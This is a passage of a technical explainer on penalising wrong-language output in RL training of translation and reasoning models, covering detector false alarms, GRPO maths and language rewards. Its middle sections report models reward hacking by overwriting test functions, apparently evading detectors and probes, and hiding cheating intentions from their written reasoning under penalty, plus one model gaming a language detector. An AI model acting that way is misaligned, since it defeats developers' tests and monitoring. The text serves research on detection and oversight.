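| fastText-176 | 0.775 | 0.90% | 0.566 | 0.79% |
| GlotLID, same languages | 0.987 | 0.42% | 0.868 | 0.30% |
| CLD3 | 0.753 | 0.98% | 0.544 | 0.99% |
| GlotLID, same languages | 0.978 | 0.51% | 0.868 | 0.33% |

These results are for the first version of GlotLID, and later versions cover more languages. The UDHR results overstate how well all three identifiers perform, because Kargaran and colleagues removed the shortest 35 per cent of sentences in each language.

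The older identifiers do badly partly because the test includes languages they were not trained on. When Kargaran and colleagues allowed only labels for languages known to be in the test, fastText-176's F1 on FLORES rose to 0.881. A developer who knows that a model tends to drift into English could likewise restrict the identifier's labels to English, the source language and the target language.

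Kargaran and colleagues designed GlotLID for collecting clean text from the web, where including a sentence in the wrong language is worse than losing a good one. They therefore recommend a high confidence threshold, below which the identifier returns "undetermined". If a penalty treats "undetermined" as the wrong language, a high threshold will make it reject correct translations more often. A developer who mainly wants to avoid false alarms should instead penalise an answer only when the identifier assigns high confidence to another language.

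### Rare offenders and false alarms

Even when a detector is accurate, many of its flags are false alarms if the failure is rare. Suppose a detector flags 98 per cent of bad outputs (its recall) and 1 per cent of good ones (its false-alarm rate). If 1.2 per cent of outputs are bad, then 10,000 outputs include 120 bad ones, of which the detector flags about 118. It also flags about 99 of the 9,880 good outputs, so only about 54 per cent of the penalties fall on bad outputs.

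In general, if q is the share of outputs that offend, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of penalties that are justified is

rq / (rq + f(1 − q)).

| Share of outputs that offend | Share of penalties on real offenders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1.2% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

The penalties therefore become less accurate as training succeeds, even if the detector doesn't change. The 1.2 per cent figure is realistic because it is the share of non-Chinese output that Ichihara and colleagues still measured when they combined GRPO with a penalty.

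GRPO penalises a wrongly flagged answer as heavily as a correctly flagged one. If it is the only flagged answer in a group of eight, it gets an advantage of −2.65, however good the translation is. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, this would happen to a good answer in about 8 per cent of groups.

The harm from false positives depends on which answers the detector wrongly flags. If the errors are random, they affect good answers of every kind equally often, so over many updates they mostly add noise. If they depend on the content, training steers the model away from that content. For example, a check that wrongly flags Chinese sentences containing names in Latin letters would teach the model to drop the names or write them in Chinese characters, even where a reader would prefer the original. But if the check flags every answer to a prompt, perhaps because the source text is little more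 than a username, the penalty has no effect under GRPO, which scores answers to the same prompt relative to each other.

The penalty can still work even when few of its deductions are justified. On average it deducts rP from an offender and fP from a good answer, where P is its size. The difference is (r − f)P, or 0.97P in this example, regardless of how rare offenders have become. But the false alarms reduce the quality of the good answers.

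### One detector for training and grading

Ichihara and colleagues used langdetect both to apply the penalty and to count failures, so any consistent mistake it makes would affect both the training and the failure count.

Their own figures suggest that such mistakes were common. The test set has 997 sentences, but langdetect classified only 851 of the reference translations as Chinese. If every sentence had a reference, langdetect rejected about 15 per cent of the human translations. More than half of the test sentences are social media posts, which are often short and full of names. With a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent and the other figures unchanged, only about 7 per cent of the penalised translations would actually be in the wrong language.

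Dividing by 851 instead of 997 allows for these rejections, but it can hide failures. MO-GRPO with the penalty produced about 846 outputs that langdetect recognised as Chinese, which gives a failure rate of 0.6 per cent. The other 151 outputs could all have been in English without changing that figure. This is unlikely, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, clearly preferred this model's translations and did not rely on langdetect.

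In WALAR, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues used GlotLID to check the language of answers in the reward, to count wrong-language answers in the evaluation, and to decide which answers get the lowest possible score from xCOMET, MetricX and Gemini. They report that the share of LLaMAX's translations into Swahili that GlotLID identified as Swahili rose from 83 to nearly 100 per cent. On its own, this rise could mean either that the model wrote more Swahili or only that it wrote text GlotLID was more likely to label as Swahili.

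The spBLEU scores help decide between these explanations, because they don't involve GlotLID. For translation into Swahili, spBLEU rose from 13.2 to 17.2, so at least part of the improvement was real. The human judges compared only two language pairs, neither of which included Swahili.

An independent check needs labels that were not used in training. A second identifier would help only where it makes different mistakes from the first. Many identifiers rely on character sequences and are trained on similar texts, such as Wikipedia, so they may share errors, like the reward models in the ensembles described earlier.

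A better check is to have speakers of each target language read random samples of the output. Reading flagged answers shows how many of the penalties are justified, and reading accepted answers shows how many the detector should have flagged. If a reader finds none of these among 300 accepted answers, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent, with about 95 per cent confidence. It takes little effort to estimate the detector's false-alarm rate before training by running it on human translations. The developer should repeat the reading after training, because the model's output will have changed.

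### Imperfect detectors in a coding task

A benchmark from December 2025 compared good and bad detectors. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The prompt named the function that would test the model's solution, and a deliberate flaw in the environment let the model replace that function by writing its own with the same name. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it passed the model's test function but failed the real one.

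Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of cases. In every run without a remedy, it found the flaw within about 80 to 100 steps. It then hacked on 79 per cent of test problems, and on another 14 per cent it solved the problem correctly but tried to replace the tests anyway.

The researchers compared two remedies for answers flagged by a detector. One applies a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. The other, which they call screening, discards the flagged answers so that they don't affect the update. They ran each combination of detector and remedy three times.

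With an exact detector, which ran the real tests, the penalty kept hacking at about zero and screening kept it at 0.9 per cent. The models also ended up better at programming than a model trained without the flaw, and the researchers could not explain why. Screening may have done slightly worse because it doesn't discourage any behaviour. The screened model kept trying to replace the tests in solutions that were otherwise correct, which can lead back to hacking.

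They then flipped some of the exact detector's labels at random, so that it was right 90 or 70 per cent of the time. The penalty still reduced hacking more than screening did, but it also harmed the model's programming ability more. With the 90 per cent detector, the model learned to hack in one of the three penalised runs, and the average hacking rate was 15 per cent.

The researchers traced that failure to the size of the penalty. A hack earned 3.5 points if the detector missed it and 0.5 if the detector caught it. With 90% of hacks caught, the average was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, still more than the 0.5 that an honest but wrong solution usually earned. They calculate that deducting 4 points instead of 3 would have lowered the average for a hack to −0.1. But a larger deduction would also have penalised good solutions more heavily when the detector flagged them by mistake.

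One of two more realistic detectors was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It was right only about 80 per cent of the time during training, but no run penalised with it learned to hack. That was a better result than the exact detector gave with 10 per cent of its labels flipped. The researchers suggest that the probe may pick up precursors of hacking. When they used it for screening instead, one run in three learned to hack.

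The other detector was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each solution. It caught roughly 85 to 95 per cent of hacks, but only about half of its overall judgements were right. If hacks were rare, it must also have flagged about half of the solutions that were not hacks. At a hacking rate of 1 per cent, fewer than 2 per cent of its penalties would have fallen on real hacks. The penalty still protected against hacking, as expected from the difference between the detector's recall and its false-alarm rate, but the model being trained learned much less about programming. Screening with the same detector failed in two runs out of three.

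Across all runs, programming performance tended to be better when the detector was more accurate, with correlations of 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. Accuracy had no significant relationship with hacking. At the same accuracy, screening reduced programming performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than a penalty did. But hacking exceeded 20 per cent in four screened runs and only one penalised run, so the penalty was the safer choice for preventing the hack.

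The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which needs no detector. The developer uses a system prompt during training to tell the model that it should pass the tests or exploit flaws, then removes the prompt afterwards. The model is meant to associate hacking with the prompt and not hack without it. This gave only partial protection, and the results varied greatly between runs. The most protective prompt, which described the flaw explicitly, also reduced programming performance the most.

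In online comments on the benchmark, one independent researcher reported that the environment worked as described. Another ran it without a remedy and saw almost no hacking, and the commenters didn't establish why. Such differences matter because there were only three runs per setting.

In the runs that learned to hack despite a detector, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. The researchers suspected that the models were learning to evade it. A commenter who had worked on a related study proposed another explanation, that training on hacks changes how the model regards them. In a 20-question quiz, the original model endorsed overriding the tests in 6 answers. This rose to 10 after training with no probe and to 14 after training with a penalty based on a probe. Fine-tuning a model on examples of hacks, without a detector, raised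 it to between 10 and 12. Under either explanation, a developer needs to retest the detector after training against it.

### Penalising an act or a sign of it

The exact detector in the coding benchmark checked for the hack itself, so the model could avoid the penalty only by stopping the hack. A language check on a translation is nearly as direct, because answering in the wrong language is itself the failure. Other detectors look for a sign that usually accompanies the failure, so the model can avoid the penalty either by stopping the behaviour or by continuing it without the sign.

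The best-known sign is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. This reasoning may include a plan to cheat on a programming test, which makes it useful for monitoring. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) reports what happened when training penalised such statements. A moderate amount of this training helped, but with more of it, the model still cheated at a substantial rate and its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. The paper recommends against putting strong training pressure on the written reasoning.

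*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports a similar outcome. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

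A developer who measured success by reading the reasoning would have seen the 61 per cent fall and missed the rise. Using one language identifier for both training and grading creates the same problem, but here the damage is greater because the penalty also makes the reasoning less useful to developers, who need it to find failures nobody has listed. Where a program can check the act itself, the developer can penalise the act and keep the reasoning as independent evidence.

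### Balancing also relies on imperfect scorers

Balancing avoids false alarms from a detector, but it still depends on scorers that make mistakes. For example, one of the balanced objectives was the readability formula that gave an English sentence a nearly perfect score.

Giving two scorers equal influence doesn't give equal influence to the qualities they are meant to measure. Suppose an accuracy score has a correlation of 0.9 with real accuracy, and a readability score has a correlation of 0.5 with real readability. With two uncorrelated objectives, MO-GRPO gives each score a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. If the scorers' errors are unrelated to everything else, real accuracy then has a correlation of 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.64 with the advantage, and real readability has a correlation of 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.35. Much of the readability score's influence comes from its errors. Ichihara and colleagues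 suggest that weights could reflect confidence in each scorer, but a developer would first have to measure how reliable each scorer is.

That is usually harder than measuring a detector's errors. Two speakers of Chinese will nearly always agree on whether a sentence is in Chinese, so a few hundred labelled examples are enough to estimate a language check's error rate. But the same speakers may well disagree on which of two translations is easier to read.

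Combining the penalty with balancing can reduce the damage from a detector's mistakes. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one translation in a group of eight, and that translation is 1.5 standard deviations above the group's mean in accuracy. Under plain GRPO with a large penalty, its advantage is about −2.65. If the penalty affects only the readability score, as in the English–Chinese experiment, MO-GRPO gives the translation about −2.65 for readability and +1.5 for accuracy, a total of −1.15. Training still suppresses the good translation, but less than half as strongly. A correctly flagged translation that scores well on accuracy is also penalised less, so the combination works best when the other objectives also give the failure low scores.

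## When the penalised language switch helps the model reason

A translation in the wrong language is useless, so a penalty that prevents it loses nothing of value. But a model asked a maths question in Ukrainian may reason in English and still give the correct number. If it reasons better in English, a penalty for switching makes its answers worse.

In ordinary replies, discouraging the wrong language seems to do little harm. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, fine-tuned two models on pairs of replies to Korean prompts, with a Korean reply to imitate and an English one to avoid. When they sampled from OLMo2-7B with a lot of randomness, the share of replies that were more than nine-tenths Korean rose from 7.5 per cent before fine-tuning to 99 per cent after it. Scores on a Korean general-knowledge test did not fall significantly, but they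 did not run harder reasoning tests, where a drop would be most likely.

### DeepSeek-R1's language reward

DeepSeek met the problem in reasoning in January 2025. Its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mixed languages as it worked, mainly English and Chinese. For the successor, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, added a reward for staying in one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning.

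They added this directly to the rest of the reward, which under GRPO has the same effect as deducting points for words in other languages. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a correct answer reasoned entirely in the wrong language totals 1, and so does a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the right language.

Guo and colleagues report that the language reward slightly lowered performance, which they accepted because people prefer readable reasoning. They measured the effect on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. The reward kept the model's language consistency stable during training, whereas it gradually declined without the reward. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. They also warn that DeepSeek-R1 may still reason in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese.

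### Whether switching really helps

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) tested whether switching languages improves a model's answers or is only a habit. The researchers used logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, in six languages and with two to eight islanders. They restricted the model's reasoning to a chosen script by blocking every token from other scripts, then let it write its final answer freely.

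For Hindi puzzles, reasoning in the Latin script raised accuracy by 44 to 115 per cent in relative terms, depending on the model. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese puzzles also rose when the models reasoned in Latin or Chinese script, and the models did worst when they had to reason in the puzzle's own script. But on English, French and Chinese puzzles, accuracy fell when the models had to leave the native script.

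Mixing languages didn't itself help, since allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one of them. The benefit probably comes from reasoning in a language the model knows well, which also fits the finding that models mixed languages more on harder puzzles. The largest of the three models in the script test had 70 billion parameters, so the preference isn't confined to small models. But nobody had trained these models to reason well in Hindi, and the test doesn't measure how much of the gap such training would close.

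### Cross-lingual collapse

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) examines how GRPO affects this preference. The researchers translated GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, into five languages and trained three small models with a reward for correct answers. They use the term cross-lingual collapse for what happened: accuracy rises while the reasoning drifts into the language that dominated the model's original training data, usually English.

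The table shows some of the runs. "Target words" means the share of words in the reasoning that are in the question's language.

| Model and language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Target words before | Target words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, Korean | 6.6% | 46.5% | 93.7% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Thai | 36.6% | 68.3% | 87.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
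| Llama-3.2-3B, Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 82.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Thai | 58.3% | 74.6% | 94.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Chinese | 62.0% | 69.4% | 95.5% | 94.1% |

The reward for correctness doesn't depend on language, but it can still favour English. Suppose the model writes eight answers, reasoning in Ukrainian for six and in English for two. Two of the Ukrainian answers and both English ones are correct. Half the group is right, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to −2 for the Ukrainian answers and +2 for the English ones, so the next group will probably contain more English.

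Harder training problems speed up the switch away from Korean. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept reasoning in Korean when it trained only on GSM8K. When the researchers added harder problems, its share of Korean words on MATH500, a more difficult test, fell from 86.5 to 2.1 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 27.1 to 46.7 per cent. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the extra training problems rather than the language switch.

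But a model can also improve without switching languages. Llama gained 16 points in Thai while still reasoning mostly in Thai, nearly as much as it gained in Ukrainian by switching out of Ukrainian.

The researchers then tried to keep Llama reasoning in Ukrainian. One reward added half a point times the share of Ukrainian words. Another added half a point if at least half the words were Ukrainian and the reasoning was longer than ten words. A third method left the reward unchanged and replaced answers that were mostly in English with new samples before the update. They also tried sampling with less randomness so that the model produced English solutions less often.

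| Training | Accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| Correctness only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Reward for share of Ukrainian | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Reward above a threshold | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Discarding English answers | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Less random sampling | 65.6% | 81.2% |

Every remedy preserved the language but lost some of the accuracy gained from training. The two language rewards kept about half of the 17-point gain, and less random sampling kept about two thirds. All four versions still solve more problems than the untrained model and show their working in Ukrainian, so whether a developer sees this as a loss depends on the baseline.

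### The price that each reward sets

A language reward penalises switching to English, and simple algebra shows how large the penalty is. Let p be the probability of a correct answer when the model reasons in English, and q the probability when it reasons in the user's language. A correct answer earns 1 point.

| Reward | Average for English | Average for the user's language | English earns more when |
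|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | q | p > q |
| Correctness + 0.5 for the right language | p | q + 0.5 | p − q > 0.5 |
| Correctness × 0.7, or × 1 in the right language | 0.7p | q | q < 0.7p |
| Correctness, or −1 in the wrong language | −1 | q | never |

The second reward gives readable reasoning the same weight as 50 percentage points of accuracy. The third is a gate, so it still rewards English on a problem that the model can solve only in English. The last is a ban, which puts no limit on how much accuracy can be lost for readable reasoning. If the model can't solve a problem in the user's language, it has to reason in that language anyway and fail.

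These conditions apply to each prompt separately. They are also averages, so they predict the direction of training only roughly.

### M-Thinker

M-Thinker, the method that Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Think Natively*, combines a ban with help in reasoning. An answer scores −1 if its format is wrong or if the langdetect program finds any language other than the question's in the reasoning or the answer. Otherwise the reward is

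correctness × (1 + alignment).

To compute the alignment score, a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, compares the reasoning with a correct English solution that the trained model wrote earlier for the same problem. DeepSeek-V3 lists the key intermediate results in the English solution, such as equations and calculated values. The score is the share of these results, from 0 to 1, that also appear in the reasoning in the other language. A wrong answer gets no credit for alignment.

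Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on about 20,000 correct solutions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. For reinforcement learning, they chose problems that the model solved only some of the time. They repeated the selection and training once for two of their three models.

The next table gives averages over ten languages on MMATH, a set of 374 maths problems. The "small bonus" reward gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language.

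| Training | Right language, 1.5B | Accuracy, 1.5B | Right language, 7B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 37.3% | 25.6% | 58.6% |
| Correctness only | 15.5% | 50.0% | 18.2% | 65.4% |
| Small bonus | 18.6% | 48.0% | 75.1% | 58.6% |
| Ban without alignment | 95.8% | 35.8% | 95.8% | 58.8% |
| M-Thinker, first round | 91.8% | 39.9% | 96.9% | 58.9% |
| M-Thinker, second round | 89.5% | 44.6% | 95.5% | 65.0% |

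M-Thinker is more accurate than the untrained models, and its answers are far more often both correct and in the right language. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers meeting both conditions rose from 18.0 to 63.3 per cent. But after one round of training each, the models trained only for correctness were more accurate than M-Thinker, by 10 points at the smaller size and 6.6 at the larger. The larger M-Thinker model nearly caught up after a second round, which the correctness-only model didn't get.

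The alignment reward contributed less to this than the method's design suggests, and far less than the second round of training. On the smaller model, the reward reduced the accuracy lost to the ban from 14.3 to 10.1 points. On the larger model, it barely changed average accuracy, although it raised accuracy by 1.6 points in the five training languages.

The small bonus can be too weak to prevent the switch to English. Under that reward, switching increases the total reward when it raises accuracy by more than 0.1/0.9, or about 11 points. In the training languages, correctness-only training beat the ban without alignment by 18 points on the smaller model, and that model switched to English in all of them despite the small bonus. On the larger model the lead was 10 points, and the bonus prevented the switch in four of the five languages. The exception was Korean, where accuracy differed most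 between correctness-only training and M-Thinker's first round. The close match between the 11-point threshold and these results may be partly luck, because the leads come from test scores rather than success rates on the training problems.

The third model's accuracy (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) fell from 78.0 to 74.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it had already learned to translate a question into English, reason in English and translate the answer back, and that M-Thinker disrupted this.

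The consistency figures also come from langdetect, the detector used in training. People who read a sample of the responses found mixed languages in 29 per cent of those from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7 per cent of those from the larger one. In Arabic, which wasn't a training language, the figures were 80 and 35 per cent. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that M-Thinker often produced reasoning full of English and Chinese words. The paper suggests that the model kept its stronger English or Chinese reasoning to earn the alignment reward and inserted just enough of the target language to pass the detector.

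### Where the cost comes from

More recent experiments separate the performance lost by using a language from the performance lost through the training that teaches it. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed Qwen3-4B through several stages on competition maths, using PPO instead of GRPO for reinforcement learning. One run rewarded only correctness. The other initially gave 0.7 points for correctness and 0.3 for the right language, then switched to the gate in the table of prices, so that wrong answers no longer received the language bonus.

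| Stage | Correct | Right language | Correct, right language and finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2% | 39.8% | 28.6% |
| After multilingual fine-tuning | 61.4% | 99.4% | 60.2% |
| Then correctness only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| Then language reward with gate | 60.1% | 99.8% | 60.0% |

The figures are averages over Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian. The language reward barely reduced accuracy during reinforcement learning, since the model that went back to English was no more accurate than the one trained with the reward. The model may have gone back to English because its solutions in other languages often failed to finish. After fine-tuning, 21 per cent of the non-English solutions never finished, mostly because they got stuck in loops, compared with 3 per cent of the English ones.

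The large loss came earlier, during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on English solutions alone lowered accuracy on English problems about as much as multilingual fine-tuning did, so Li, Li and colleagues attribute the loss to fine-tuning on outside solutions, which seems to have overwritten some of the model's earlier maths training. A developer who saw only the first and last rows would wrongly blame the language reward for a 16-point drop. However, the run with the language reward processed about three times as many training examples as the correctness-only run, which may have hidden a small loss of accuracy from the language reward.

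Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, made the broadest comparison, with nine models and 11 training languages. They gave correct answers an extra half point for reasoning in English in some runs, and for reasoning in the language of the prompt in others. In the training languages, reasoning in English scored an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model. The gap was much larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese or Japanese. It also exceeded these averages for the small model gemma-3-1b-it on easy maths problems, where reasoning in English scored at least 10 points higher in some languages, and 6.6 points higher when the model trained on all the languages together.

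These averages may understate the harm for the languages a model handles worst. Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in a language only if the untrained model already used it in at least 2.5 per cent of its reasoning, because a model can't learn from a reward it never receives.

Making a model larger doesn't reliably remove the conflict. In the cross-lingual collapse experiments, OLMo-2-7B almost completely stopped using Chinese as its accuracy rose from 49.7 to 83.3 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 83.0 to 91.3 per cent and kept over 90 per cent of its words in Chinese. The difference is probably due to how much Chinese each model had learned, since OLMo's training data were mostly English. All the training comparisons here stop at 8 billion parameters, so the severity of the conflict in the largest current models is unknown.

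### Telling a fault from a cost

Whether to penalise a language switch in the reasoning depends first on who reads it. A student who wants to learn a method in Thai gets little from an English solution, even if the final number is right. The wrong language is a fault in that case, and a ban is reasonable. If users see only the answer, a developer can penalise the language of the answer and leave the reasoning alone. Wang, Lange and colleagues found that models mostly answer in the user's language anyway, even after reasoning in another.

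Some people read the model's reasoning to check the model rather than to learn from it. A safety team, for example, may prefer reasoning in the language its members and monitoring tools understand best, which may not be the user's.

The developer can then measure how much a ban on switching languages reduces accuracy by training two copies of the same starting model on the same amount of data, one with a reward for correctness alone and one with the ban. The developer should compare them separately in each language. In M-Thinker's first round, the larger model was 5 points less accurate in French and 13 points less accurate in Korean than after correctness-only training, and a developer might accept the loss in French but not the one in Korean.

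If banning the language switch would reduce accuracy too much, a developer can instead add a reward for the right language, weighted by how much accuracy they would give up for readable reasoning. A developer who would give up at most 10 points can add 0.1 for the right language to a reward of 1 for correctness. The model may then still switch to English where that improves accuracy by more than 10 points, as the developer has chosen to allow. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* proposes adjusting the weight during training with a Lagrange multiplier, which would rise when the share of target-language words starts to fall. It also suggests letting the model reason in any form and then write a short explanation for the user, who would have to trust that the explanation matches the reasoning.

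A cross-lingual training signal may reduce the loss of accuracy before the developer has to choose between accuracy and language consistency. *LANG* (2026) reports that making Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct restate each question in the target language raised consistency from 23.3 to 85.1 per cent but lowered accuracy by 11.3 per cent. It reports a milder trade-off with its own method, which trains the model with hints adapted to each language and a reward for consistency. The developer can test such a signal on a particular model by adding it to both copies and checking whether the gap in accuracy shrinks. Speakers of the language should also read the reasoning, because the gap would also appear to close if the model used English steps that the detector missed.
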